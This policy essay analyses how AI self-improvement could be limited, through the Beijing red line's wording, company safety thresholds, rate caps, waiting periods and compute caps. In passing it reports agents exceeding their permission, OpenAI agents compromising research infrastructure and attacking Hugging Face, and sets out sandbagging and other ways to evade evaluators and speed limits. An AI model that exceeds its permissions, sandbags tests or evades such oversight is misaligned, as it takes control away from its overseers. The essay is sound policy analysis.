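The dates are close together, but the methods rely heavily on data from one company, Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources would be. If Anthropic's staff overestimate their gains, or if its index exaggerates recent progress, several of the dates are too early. Most of the simple methods ignore the further acceleration that automation would bring, so their dates could be too late. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and say the modelling may contain errors.

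Their earlier models had also been badly wrong. Less than three months before, even the most aggressive one gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. They have several ideas about what went wrong but no firm explanation. Since the models were so wrong about the present, forecasts for 2027 could also be wrong, in either direction.

A superhuman AI researcher would not necessarily act without permission. If AI did all of a company's research better than people, the company could still choose the AI's goals (case 2), or it could lose control of the AI (case 3). The forecasts are about when AI will be able to do the work and contain little about who will be in charge.

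### Closest to case 4, but faster

Current practice most resembles case 4, in which engineers use AI every day but choose the experiments and decide what goes into the next model. Google DeepMind's October findings match it almost exactly, including the steady pace. People at OpenAI also still set priorities and decide which results to follow up. People at Anthropic direct the work in much the same way, but progress there is probably about twice as fast as before, which puts the company between case 4, where the speed is 1, and case 2, where it is 5. Even the top of METR's range, 3, is well short of case 2. AI also cannot yet do the most important research without people.

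No public evidence points to case 3, in which unapproved successors train one another. In 2026, agents exceeded their permission, which shows that something like case 1 could happen, but none of those agents was improving itself.

We can be fairly confident that people still direct the most important work. Three companies report this, METR looked inside one of them, and Claude's poor results against strong human decisions also support it. It is less clear how closely people direct the rest, since they can choose every goal and still approve code they have barely read. The speed is much more uncertain. Anthropic has probably accelerated, but a true speedup factor of 1.3 would leave it close to case 4, the ordinary one, while a factor of 3 would put it halfway to case 2. Outsiders can't narrow that range while most of the evidence remains secret.

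## Could a company building automated researchers comply by approving its own work?

If AI did nearly all of a company's research, people there could still choose the goals and approve each new model. If governments had enacted the Beijing red line word for word, the company's lawyer would have to work out what it permitted. Reading it as law is a little unfair to the scientists who met in Beijing, since they were not drafting a statute, and IDAIS asked for more work on making the red lines testable by regulators. But a treaty could easily borrow their language, and companies would then read it closely.

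### The Beijing line, phrase by phrase

The line rules out any system "able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". The company's lawyer might start with the term "AI system", which the statement does not define. The term could mean one model, one running agent, or a research platform with thousands of agents. Suppose one model writes training code, another generates data, a third designs chips, and an engineer starts the run that produces a fourth. If each model counts separately, none has improved itself, and it is hard to argue that any one of them created the fourth. A company with the many specialised systems Drexler expected could easily make this argument. A regulator could reply that the platform is the system and that it has improved.

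Taken literally, "improve itself" covers even an agent that saves a useful note for next time. Nobody would enforce that, so the lawyer would propose a narrower meaning, such as a change to the model's own weights. The company could then let its agents rewrite all the software around the model, including its tools, its memory and the code that determines how fast it runs. A model with unchanged weights might do ten times as much research that way. The campaign's example avoids trivial cases by covering only significant improvements, but twenty small changes that each make a system 10% better would together make it 6.7 times as good.

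The words "able to" make the line a rule about what a system could do as well as what it does. An automated researcher with the skill to train a better model alone, and access to the chips and weights it needed, would be able to improve itself without approval even if it always asked first. So besides approving the work, the company has to make sure the system could not go ahead without approval, for example by leaving control of the training chips with people. IDAIS puts the burden of proof on developers, who would have to offer convincing evidence such as rigorous tests or mathematical proofs. OpenAI would have struggled to provide such evidence in July 2026, when its agents compromised its research infrastructure.

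Approval must be "explicit", so managers cannot approve a model just by failing to object. But explicit approval need not be specific, informed or recent. A board could vote in January to let its automated researchers train successive models until December, though no member could know what those models would be like.

The approval must also be "human", but any human can give it. As an ordinary user, Conitzer asked an AI to train the largest language model it could from scratch and then improve it. The AI did both without detailed instructions. The resulting model was not very good, but if it had been better than the AI that trained it, Conitzer's request would have counted as explicit human approval.

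The Beijing line's phrase "approval and assistance" can be read as requiring people to help with the improvement as well as consent to it. Jack Clark of Anthropic told Axios in May 2026 that by the end of 2028 there would probably be an AI system that someone could tell to "make a better version of yourself" and that would then do so completely autonomously. The person who typed that request would have approved the work but not assisted with it, unless typing it counts as assistance. So the Beijing line arguably forbids the most autonomous kind of self-improvement even when a person orders it. The campaign's example, which requires only authorisation, permits it.

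Requiring human assistance can also protect people in a way that requiring approval cannot, because an agent can proceed without approval but not without something that only people can supply. Dropping "and assistance" removes this protection and the only words in the line that limit how much of an approved project AI may do.

The Beijing line sets no minimum amount of human assistance. Conitzer's working group considered a process in which people keep supplying hardware and AI does everything else. A company could count that as assistance, or count a technician pressing the button to start a training run. It could then claim to comply by reserving one such task for a person and recording that the person did it.

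The line's second sentence extends the ban to new systems, but only those "of similar or greater abilities". Agents could still build weaker models without approval, including small ones that each do a single research task well. It would also be hard to classify a new model that was better than its maker at designing experiments and worse at everything else. The exception for human approval and assistance also applies to new systems, so a company may create a far more capable successor if it meets those conditions.

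The campaign's example has no such sentence, so a company could argue that a newly trained successor is neither a copy of the old system nor an improved version of it. On that reading, the ban might not cover even the unapproved successors in case 3. The campaign surely does not intend this, but a court might have to decide what the wording covers.

### Who is trying to build automated researchers

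By its own measurements, OpenAI reached the first goal on its published timetable, an automated research intern, on time in September 2026. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* notes that the announcement came a day after the company acknowledged another incident of misalignment. OpenAI's next goal is an automated researcher by March 2028. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, explains that this system would choose what to investigate and would need less human help and oversight when running experiments.

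By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 working days of agent effort for every working day of human labour. Before June, agents had run for less time in total than people worked. But over the previous six months, people had still intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI could therefore show plenty of human assistance today, but an automated researcher would need less, so the company's compliance would depend more on approval alone.

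A company's own managers could supply the approval that both red-line texts require. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes that the company focuses its research on recursive self-improvement (RSI) because it sees no other way to remain at the frontier. One of its three main aims is to build an automated researcher, work with it on alignment, and find ways for people to remain part of the process. But Pachocki does not think that greatly accelerating AI research, especially in the short term, is necessarily the right choice for researchers collectively. OpenAI also admits that it does not know how to reach full RSI safely. It thinks the decision to proceed should depend partly on informed democratic choices, which is a stricter condition than either red-line text contains.

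Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, forecast a more than 60% chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028. This is not a company target, but Anthropic could build such a model.

Some start-ups work entirely on self-improvement. The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million* reports that Recursive considers recursive self-improvement the "fastest path to superintelligence". The company plans to build AI that improves AI, then apply the same approach to other sciences. According to The Next Web (2026), its investors include Alphabet's venture capital arm and the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD, and part of its mission is to build systems that continuously optimise themselves. Conitzer also lists Ricursive Intelligence, Mirendil and Discovery Loop as companies working in this area.

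Recursive has already built a coding model, Flint, largely to test its automated research system. Recursive's *Introducing Flint* says that a small team of people and agents built the model from scratch in under four months. The research system helped with nearly every part, from the training data to the software that runs the finished model. Flint is small enough to run on a laptop, so it does not show that Recursive can automate frontier research. It would also be an easy case for the lawyer, because people approved the project and worked on it, and a laptop model is probably less capable than the agents that helped build it.

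### Five models in one year

Case 2 is harder. Imagine that the company produces five models in a year, and that each represents a year of progress at the past rate. In January, the board approves the programme and its budget, authorises the automated researchers to develop successive models until December, and puts the chief scientist in charge of approving each one. The year might then go like this:

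| Model | What the automated researchers do | What people do | Time spent on approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Propose, run and interpret experiments | Choose among the proposals, repair failed runs and study the results | Two weeks |
| 2 | Also plan the whole training run | Choose one of three plans | One week |
| 3 | Also write the safety tests | Read a summary and start the run | Two days |
| 4 | Also recommend whether to proceed | Accept the recommendation and start the run | One hour |
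| 5 | Everything, including starting the run | Nothing, because the January resolution still applies | None |

The company clearly has approval and assistance for the first two models. For the third, the chief scientist relies on a summary of tests that AI wrote, but the approval is still explicit and a person starts the run. The fourth model has only nominal approval, because the chief scientist cannot assess it in an hour. Yet the Beijing line does not require the approver to understand the model, so the company still complies.

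Even a diligent chief scientist would have trouble knowing what to approve. The line covers creating a new system, so approval has to come before training. But Pachocki describes large training runs as experiments that sometimes surprise the people who conduct them, so the chief scientist would approve a plan and learn only later what the model could do. Pachocki also reports that OpenAI can rely less and less on reading a model's written reasoning to check for misbehaviour, so an approver might have worse evidence for later models than for earlier ones.

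The fifth model raises two possible problems for the company. If every model needs its own approval, the January resolution is not enough. Nobody has assisted with this model either, unless keeping the data centre running counts as assistance. The company could solve both problems in a minute by having the chief scientist sign a form and press the button. Under the campaign's example, a valid January resolution would be enough, and nobody would have to press a button.

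The company could be in breach earlier because of the words "able to". The agents needed access to the training chips to start the fifth run. Once they had that access and the skill to do everything else, the company owned a system that could improve itself without people, and it was in breach even if the agents never used the access. To avoid this, the company would have to leave people in control of the chips and show that the agents could not take control. This is a serious requirement, and perhaps the hardest part of the Beijing line to satisfy, since Pachocki thinks models are becoming superhuman at breaking into and out of computer systems. But a company with excellent security could meet it and still run the programme as fast as it liked.

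In this example, people spend a little over three weeks of the year on approval. If the length of the tasks AI can complete grew along the older trend, a system that could handle 16-hour tasks in January would handle tasks of about 6,000 hours by December, or roughly three years of full-time work for one person. This growth doesn't affect whether the company has complied.

The chief scientist could refuse to approve the fourth model, and companies do sometimes hold back. After its models attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. But when it placed further restrictions on its Astra model in August, researchers used the chips for other models. In the training work that OpenAI analysed, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week, while the amount for other models rose by 17%, offsetting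 about 85% of the decline. A company that refused one successor could similarly switch its automated researchers to another and approve that instead.

The rest of the Beijing statement would give governments more power than the line itself would. IDAIS wants developers to register the largest models and training runs with their governments, and wants governments to have ways to limit the spread and use of dangerous models. Officials could notice five registrations in a year and step in, but they would have to argue that the models were dangerous, because the company would have the required approvals.

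### Precursors and rubber stamps

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who heads the French Center for AI Safety, was a lead organiser of the Global Call. On LessWrong in 2025, he responded to a commenter who had suggested that the most important red line would be one against superintelligence itself. Segerie replied that people also need a red line on the "precursors to this type of system", and that this was why there was one on self-improvement.

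The commenter pointed out that AI companies already used AI to write code, help design hardware and evaluate models, so perhaps the ban should cover only fully autonomous self-improvement. But a person who approved an AI's decisions without scrutiny might not slow an intelligence explosion very much, especially at a very aggressive company. The commenter wondered whether regulators would need to measure the autonomy of a company's research and permit only what was "somewhat autonomous". Even then, the rule might delay superintelligence without preventing it.

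The objection is strongest against a company that never intends to refuse itself permission. At a more cautious company, having to sign an approval might prompt someone to stop a dangerous project. But a ban has to work on aggressive companies too, and they are the least likely to refuse.

Segerie's reason for the red line is also hard to reconcile with an exception for approved work. If a system is dangerous because it could lead to superintelligence, its owner's approval doesn't make it less dangerous. Yet the company in case 2 might build five systems in a year that are precursors by Segerie's reasoning, each more capable than the last, without breaking the rule. The campaign's website, *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l’IA*, defines red lines as prohibitions on things too dangerous to permit "under any circumstances", but gives an example that permits self-improvement with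 authorisation.

The organisers never presented the example as a finished rule. Segerie said the exact wording was "pretty finicky" and should come from negotiations, and thought some of the wordings they had considered would do more harm than good. Putting a specific red line in the main statement would probably have made the project fail. Another commenter complained that the campaign's examples lacked clear thresholds, and worried that signatories thought they were agreeing to very different things. Segerie answered that safety limits for aircraft and nuclear plants are somewhat arbitrary too, and that having a limit is what matters. A technical body could define it precisely and update it as the science improved.

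This is a good answer to the complaint about thresholds. Experts could settle how large an improvement must be to count as significant, even if they had to pick a number. But they would first need to know whether the rule was meant to limit autonomy, speed or both. Defining approval more precisely would not make the rule limit speed.

The French Center for AI Safety has since called for legally precise treaty language. Its research agenda, *AI Red Lines*, warns that companies can "move the goalposts" by reinterpreting their own vague safety limits to allow the next, more powerful model. With the approval qualifier, a company could approve that model without having to reinterpret the rule.

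### The case for a narrow rule

Like a law against driving without a licence, the Beijing line can be worth having even though it sets no speed limit. Its defenders can argue that it forbids case 1, where an agent retrains itself without permission, and case 3, where people have lost control of very rapid improvement. Neither case is far-fetched, since agents have already exceeded their permission inside AI companies. To comply, a company would have to secure its weights and chips, track its training runs and make sure people could stop them. It would need the same controls to slow down an approved programme like the one in case 2.

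A narrow rule might also be easier to agree on. The campaign describes red lines as the "lowest common denominator" for states, and few governments or companies would want AI to improve itself without their knowledge. Enforcement would be simpler too. Inspectors with a complete list of training runs could check whether each one had been approved. To show that a company's AI had improved too fast, they would need a measure of capability that everyone accepted.

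The defence works only if approval has limits, though. Suppose the agents in case 2 went on to train an unplanned sixth and seventh model in November. The board had authorised them to develop successive models until December and set no other limits, so the company could answer a charge of losing control by claiming that it had approved even this runaway improvement.

The Beijing line has a similar loophole for covert improvement. An employee who secretly told agents to build a better model overnight would have given explicit human approval, and so would a thief who did the same with stolen weights. The line covers improvement that an AI hides from everyone, but it may not cover improvement that one person hides from everyone else. Even for its narrow purpose, the rule would work much better if it required approval for a particular model from someone entitled to give it.

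Even with those repairs, the rule would permit case 2 and all the dangers of speed, from unfinished safety research to a lead that nobody else can close. It could also make governments complacent, because the company could truthfully report that it had complied with the international ban on self-improvement. Signed approvals would not alert people to the point of no return. *AI Red Lines* warns that they could pass it without realising, because there may be no sharp break between today's models and superintelligence.

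This is a reason to add another rule while keeping the narrow one. A ban on unapproved self-improvement could at least make companies keep control of their own systems, whereas a speed limit that no major government accepts would protect nobody. But governments would need to make clear that a company's approval satisfies only the ban and is no defence for breaking a speed limit.

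## How could a rule limit speed?

Anyone who wants to limit the speed of AI progress has to say how to measure it and which past rate to compare it with. AI companies have tried to do both in their own safety policies.

### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

For AI self-improvement, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of capability at which the company must take precautions. A model reaches the lower level, High, when it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" would have in 2024. OpenAI must then tighten its security. This level measures productivity, which can rise a long way without models improving any faster.

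A model reaches the higher level, Critical, if it can improve itself recursively, which OpenAI equates with fully automated AI research. OpenAI accepts either of two signs of this. The first, "a superhuman research-scientist agent", is a test of autonomy because it depends on whether a model can replace a researcher. The second is a test of speed, in which the model must bring about a generation's worth of improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, in "1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024", and keep this up for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies that such a step took about twenty weeks in 2024. Once a model is Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

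The approved programme in case 2 also runs at five times the past rate. If the past rate were that of 2024, OpenAI would have to halt such a programme after several months, even though its board had approved it. OpenAI set the threshold because new risks might emerge faster than its current oversight could identify them. So the company wrote the speed view into its rules more than a year before its staff signed *Pacing the Frontier*. The previous version of the rules included self-improvement in a broader category called "model autonomy". OpenAI separated it because a rapid acceleration could be hard to track and needs different tests.

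Other companies have used tests of both autonomy and speed. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 had one test for whether a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and another for whether effective computing power would grow as much in one year as it did in two average years between 2018 and 2024. Effective computing power counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips. Anthropic has since rewritten that policy. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 had one level for AI that could replace any of Google's AI research teams, and another for progress substantially faster than in the past, but it didn't specify how much faster.

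An autonomy test alone can miss a substantial acceleration in AI research that happens before AI has fully automated it. METR criticised Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for overlooking the possibility of such an acceleration. A speed test would detect it, but only after it had begun.

### A cap on a capability index

A rate cap is a rule that limits how fast capability, or a stand-in for it, may grow. Suppose governments choose the length of the tasks that AI can complete reliably as their index. They count progress in doublings and forbid any company to exceed twice the past rate. An independent evaluator finds that a company's best model can handle 16-hour tasks in January, and that its best model a year later can handle 256-hour tasks. The company has made four doublings in a year. Whether it has broken the rule depends on which past rate the governments wrote into it:

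| Past rate | Doublings in a normal year | Longest tasks allowed after a year | Company's speed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One doubling every seven months | 1.7 | 172 hours | 2.3 | Breach |
| One doubling every four months | 3 | 1,024 hours | 1.3 | No breach |

Both past rates come from Anthropic's figures, one from the older trend and one from the newer. Any result between 172 and 1,024 hours would break the rule under the older rate but not the newer one, so the company would argue for the newer one. If the governments updated the past rate every year, a company could double its speed annually without breaking the rule, and after three years it would be going eight times as fast as at the start. OpenAI avoids this by always comparing with 2024, but the more models differ from those of 2024, the harder it becomes to say what would count as equivalent progress.

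Governments would also have to choose whose past rate to use as the baseline. If each company had to stay below twice its own earlier rate, Anthropic would probably be about at the limit already, going by METR's estimate, while Google DeepMind would have most of its allowance left. A company that started far behind and improved quickly by imitating its rivals could break the rule without ever reaching the frontier. An industry-wide baseline would treat companies more equally, but a fast company might then have to slow down immediately.

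Even if people agreed on the past rate, they would have no agreed unit of capability. In the example, the rule counts doublings. If it counted hours, a company that stayed on the older trend would gain about 11 hours in the year before January and about 36 in the year after. Its speed would seem to have more than tripled, and the rule would forbid steady growth. Counting doublings avoids this but assumes that going from one-hour tasks to two-hour tasks is as big an advance as going from 128 hours to 256, which no measurement can confirm or refute.

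Indexes that combine many benchmarks have the same problem, because nobody knows whether each extra point represents an equal amount of ability. Their scores are also imprecise. In the data behind Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 152, with uncertainty intervals about seven and eight points wide. Suppose such an index normally rises by ten points a year and the law allows twenty. In three months, a company at the normal pace would gain 2.5 points and a company at the limit would gain 5. That 2.5-point difference is much smaller than the uncertainty in a single score, so an inspector would need roughly a year of data to tell the two companies apart.

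Burtsev suggests a clearer unit, which measures research capability by the cost of completing a fixed set of tasks to a fixed standard, at fixed prices. Each tenfold fall in cost counts as the same rise in capability. Someone would still have to choose the tasks and decide how much each one counts. Tasks that no AI could do last year have no earlier cost to compare with, and those are often the ones that worry people. Burtsev calls the result a local measure, not a universal scale of intelligence.

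A developer could evade a rate cap by showing the evaluator a weaker model than the one it uses internally, by putting less effort into getting good results from the model under test, or by concentrating on abilities that the index leaves out. The model itself might also evade the cap by "sandbagging", a category in OpenAI's framework that covers models performing differently in a test from how they would in real use. An evaluator would therefore need access to unreleased models and to records of how the company uses them. METR had this kind of access at Anthropic for eleven weeks, and its estimate of the company's speed still ranged from about 1.3 to 3, so a court could not have used that evidence to decide whether the company had broken a cap of 2.

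### Perplexity as the index

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued that developers should use perplexity, an index that companies already compute, to compare their models and set shared safety standards (Pachocki, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, 2026). During pre-training, a model repeatedly predicts the next token, a word or part of a word. Perplexity measures how well it does this on text outside its training data, and a lower number is better. OpenAI takes the logarithm of perplexity and, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), measures it on a dataset of its own internal source code.

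overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives the main figures. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-4 typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 40%, and the model that did the mathematics about 47%. So a difference that looks small on this scale can matter a great deal.

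Perplexity has two advantages for a regulator. Developers watch it fall during training, so a rule could stop a run before anyone had a finished model to misuse. It also reflects improvements in algorithms, which a count of chips would miss. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), prefers it to computing power for this reason, since much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using chips more efficiently.

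But perplexity measures only pre-training. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's perplexity figures hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. OpenAI's models improved enormously in that time, mostly because of post-training and the shift to models that reason at length before they answer. A cap on how fast perplexity could fall would have done almost nothing to limit this progress. A company near its limit could likewise keep improving its models by having its automated researchers work on post-training instead of pre-training.

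Those flat years also make an awkward baseline. Suppose GPT-5.2 scored 0.90, 0.01 better than GPT-4, and OpenAI reached 0.76 within the following year. Progress in that year would be nearly forty times as fast as before. If GPT-5.2 had scored 0.89 instead, the multiple would be about eighteen. A difference of 0.01 in one old measurement would cut the company's measured speed by more than half, even though the new model was the same.

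Comparing companies is harder still, because they split text into tokens differently, and a model that uses longer tokens has fewer but harder predictions to make. Inspectors could correct for this by counting characters instead of tokens, but they would also need test text that no company had trained on. Mowshowitz thinks following the scores within one family of models would be useful enough at first. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve may be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits it has little unseen text to test on.

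A week after Pachocki's proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Downes (2026), in a piece of the same title, quotes its two principles: the limits should be "evolving", and developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. Downes, who writes about learning technology, considers this a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

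A threshold that nobody may pass without evidence could hold a company up for a long time, but only if the evidence takes time to produce. Someone also has to know where to put the thresholds. Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, says that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. If so, a government that set a threshold at 0.70 on that scale would be guessing which abilities lay beyond it.

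### A wait between generations

A simpler rule would make developers wait between generations of models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that the industry should improve its models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, sets out principles for legislation and describes what Anthropic will do voluntarily. After training each model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research on making later models more capable. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has also delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

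The effect depends mostly on the length of the wait. At five times the present pace, the gap between new models would shrink from 122 days to about 24. The table shows what a wait would do if all work on capabilities stopped until it was over:

| Wait | Time between models | Speed compared with now |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 days | 5 times |
| 14 days | 38 days | 3.2 times |
| 60 days | 84 days | 1.5 times |
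| 90 days | 114 days | 1.1 times |

On these figures, Anthropic's voluntary wait would still allow more than three times the present pace, while the longest wait that Amodei proposes for the law would bring a fivefold acceleration almost back to normal. The real effect would be smaller, because Anthropic's pledge covers only its newest model and older ones can continue the research. If the older models worked half as fast, they would need 48 days to do what the newest could do in 24, so the company could finish another model before a 60-day wait was over. A rule forbidding any new frontier model within 60 days of the last would prevent this, but the company could still make a bigger improvement in each generation.

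Inspectors would be measuring a number of days, which is much easier than measuring capability. A company's records of when training ended and which models its researchers used would show whether it had waited. But the company could call a new model a minor update that doesn't advance the frontier. It could use an unfinished version for research while training continued, before the wait had begun. It could describe work as safety research when the results would make the next model more capable. Much research improves both safety and capability, so inspectors would often find it hard to prove that a company had cheated.

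Critics mainly object that the wait is too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, optimistically assumes that six more generations would separate the start of rapid self-improvement from dangerous levels of capability, so the 14-day waits would total 84 days. After Amodei's first essay, Häggström had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and said Amodei's proposal was like slowing down to 50. He now thinks that 85 would have been more accurate and that the car needs to stop.

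Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland wants an immediate pause in AI research and development while governments negotiate an international deal. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. They disagree about how long alignment will take to solve. A waiting period suits Amodei's view much better than Lifland's, because two or three months can give testers time to examine a model but is too short for the years of research Lifland thinks are needed.

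### A cap on computing power for AI-run research

Governments could instead limit the computing power that a company devotes to research run by AI. Chips are easier to count than ability is to measure, and a regulator can set this limit without waiting for test results. Inspectors would add up the hours that chips spent running research agents and the experiments those agents started. Data-centre operators could supply the figures, so the inspectors would not have to rely entirely on the developer.

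Companies already track much of this activity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system, introduced after the attack on Hugging Face, that monitors the company's stronger models during all reinforcement learning and all tests with tools. The monitoring takes roughly a fifth as much computing power as running those models. OpenAI built it to catch dangerous behaviour, but similar records could show how much research its agents were doing.

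It is hard to decide which research counts as run by AI. If an agent proposes three experiments, an engineer picks one and the agent does the rest, the company will say that the engineer ran it. Anyone could escape the cap by having a person start each experiment, and the Beijing line's requirement of human assistance could be evaded the same way. A regulator could use a scale of automation like Epoch AI's and count every task on which AI does most of the work, even if a person supervises. This would cover the approved research in case 2. But somebody would have to rate thousands of tasks, and the ratings would change whenever the models improved.

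Better algorithms would also weaken the cap. If every year they halved the computing power an experiment needs, a fixed allowance would cover eight times as many experiments after three years. The government could keep lowering the allowance, but it would have to measure algorithmic progress to know by how much, and that is among the evidence Anthropic removed from METR's report. Even a severe cut might slow research less than people expect. In Cotra's simple model, halving the computing power for experiments lowers the rate of discovery by only about 30%.

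The cap would have to apply to a whole company, because a company could get around a cap on certain models by moving the work to others. OpenAI's researchers did this in August, when new restrictions on Astra led them to use the chips for other models. A developer might also rent chips through another company or in a country outside the agreement. Customs and tax inspectors routinely deal with problems like these, and a large data centre is hard to hide, but a developer could much more easily hide some of the work done inside one.

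### An automatic stop

Unlike a cap, an automatic stop requires a developer to halt once its speed reaches a set multiple of the past rate. The closest existing rule is OpenAI's Critical threshold, which shows how late a stop can come. Progress must stay at five times the 2024 rate for several months. If OpenAI recognised this after three months, its models would already have made fifteen months of progress at the 2024 rate.

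A lower multiple or a shorter test would act sooner. A stop triggered by one month at double speed would allow only two months' worth of ordinary progress, but it would produce many false alarms because measurements over a month are so noisy. To soften this, regulators could require an outside inspection after the first high reading and a halt only after a second. They might also combine the stop with a waiting period, which applies whether or not anyone has noticed an acceleration. This is probably the best answer to the objection that a breach is visible only afterwards, because a rule about days or chips can take effect before a measurement of speed is ready.

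Under OpenAI's framework, the company measures its own progress. An internal group of leaders makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership can reject, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* notes that OpenAI's report on its GPT-5.5 model named outside evaluators for biology, cybersecurity and sandbagging but none for self-improvement. The essay argues that independent bodies should decide when a model has crossed the threshold, because the companies have so much money at stake. A company that measures itself can also choose which two models count as a generation apart, and it could schedule a slow month to show that the acceleration had not lasted.

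Somebody also has to decide when the stop ends. OpenAI's framework requires a halt "until we have specified" safeguards that meet a Critical standard, which OpenAI itself writes. The framework has the same rule for cybersecurity, where OpenAI has already had to deal with a Critical model. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that Astra might have reached that level. It kept many of the model's training and testing jobs paused while it moved them to more secure systems, but let others that met the new requirements go ahead. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that the model was Critical and described the safeguards for releasing it.

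The stop did restrict OpenAI. The company reports that the new security work caused great cost and delay, and in mid-August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. But the stop looked more like a series of repairs than a full halt, and OpenAI alone judged when each repair was good enough. It also announced that it would revise the framework. To make such a stop more binding, a government would have to write the conditions for restarting into law and have an outside body decide when they are met.

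### Progress that comes from chips and staff

A rate cap or an automatic stop would also apply to progress that has nothing to do with AI improving itself. A company that bought twice as many chips or hired a thousand good researchers might exceed the limit even if people did all the research. As Burtsev points out, fast progress is "neither necessary nor sufficient evidence" that AI development has become self-reinforcing.

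If speed is the danger, it is not much of an objection that a speed limit would also cover progress from extra chips. Hospitals would have just as little time to patch their software as if automated research had produced the new model. The rule should then apply whatever the cause, and the government should describe it honestly as a limit on AI progress in general. Such a broad rule would be harder to pass, because it would affect companies that use little automation and countries that are only trying to catch up.

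The objection is more serious if the law is meant to target self-improvement. An inspector would then have to subtract the progress that came from chips and staff. Suppose a company is progressing 2.3 times as fast as before and the limit is 2. If AI caused 80% of the increase, the adjusted speed is 2.04 and the company is in breach, but if AI caused 70%, the adjusted speed is 1.91 and it isn't. METR could only guess at AI's share of the increase for Anthropic, even with access to its staff and private data. Burtsev would instead track the strength of the feedback over several generations, but nobody can yet measure that well enough to enforce a law.

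The cap on AI-run research and the waiting period avoid most of this problem, since they restrict what AI does in research and leave a company free to hire people. But they limit speed less reliably, because a company could obey both and still accelerate by buying more chips for experiments that people run.

### The Institute for Progress's case for preparing

Fist and Khan want the United States to be ready to slow down, but they don't think the case for doing it is strong enough yet. They find it plausible, but far from proven, that companies are close to fully automating AI research and that doing so would be very risky. In a simple forecast by METR, AI carries out more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. But the evidence on speed was mixed when they wrote. Anthropic's data suggested that its latest models were on a steeper trend, while Epoch AI's independent index had shown no recent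 acceleration as of August 2026.

Fist and Khan's main argument for acting under this uncertainty is that governments will probably intervene anyway if rapid self-improvement turns out to be dangerous. Without preparation, frightened politicians could rush through a crude law. They give the proposed ban on AI data centres as an example. It would slow AI research but also take away computing power that could help the economy or solve problems in other fields.

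One proposal for slowing down, if that ever becomes necessary, has two parts. The government would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, with thresholds based on rigorous analysis. It would then give companies incentives to shift resources to safety work and to applied tools like AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Such a temporary limit need not slow innovation overall, and the safety work could later allow faster AI progress.

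Thresholds might also help people who disagree about the future agree on a law. Someone who thinks chip shortages will prevent a great acceleration should not mind a limit at five times the past rate, because they expect companies never to reach it. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion would welcome the protection. This works best for a high limit with a fixed baseline. A limit just above the present pace would soon affect companies whichever side was right, and the two sides would go back to arguing about whether it was worthwhile.

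Fist and Khan don't specify numbers for a rule. They ask whether it should apply to research above a certain speed or to particular kinds of research, whether the government should influence where the freed resources go, and how long policymakers have to decide. In the meantime, they recommend seven kinds of preparation, which they plan to develop into 23 specific policies. They say the government should learn more about automated research inside companies, build its own expertise, plan how to manage the risks, and support technology for verifying agreements. It should also invest in society's resilience to AI, extend the American lead, and keep international cooperation possible.

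A commenter on the essay saw a contradiction in the sixth of these. Extending the lead would presumably mean making American models more capable as fast as possible, perhaps through the same research that the policy might need to slow. Fist and Khan want a longer lead because they think it would give the country more time to manage the risks. But it would do so only if someone eventually used the lead to slow down, and companies would have strong reasons to keep extending it instead. Restricting rivals' access to chips could lengthen the lead without speeding up American research, though it might make a joint agreement with China harder to reach.

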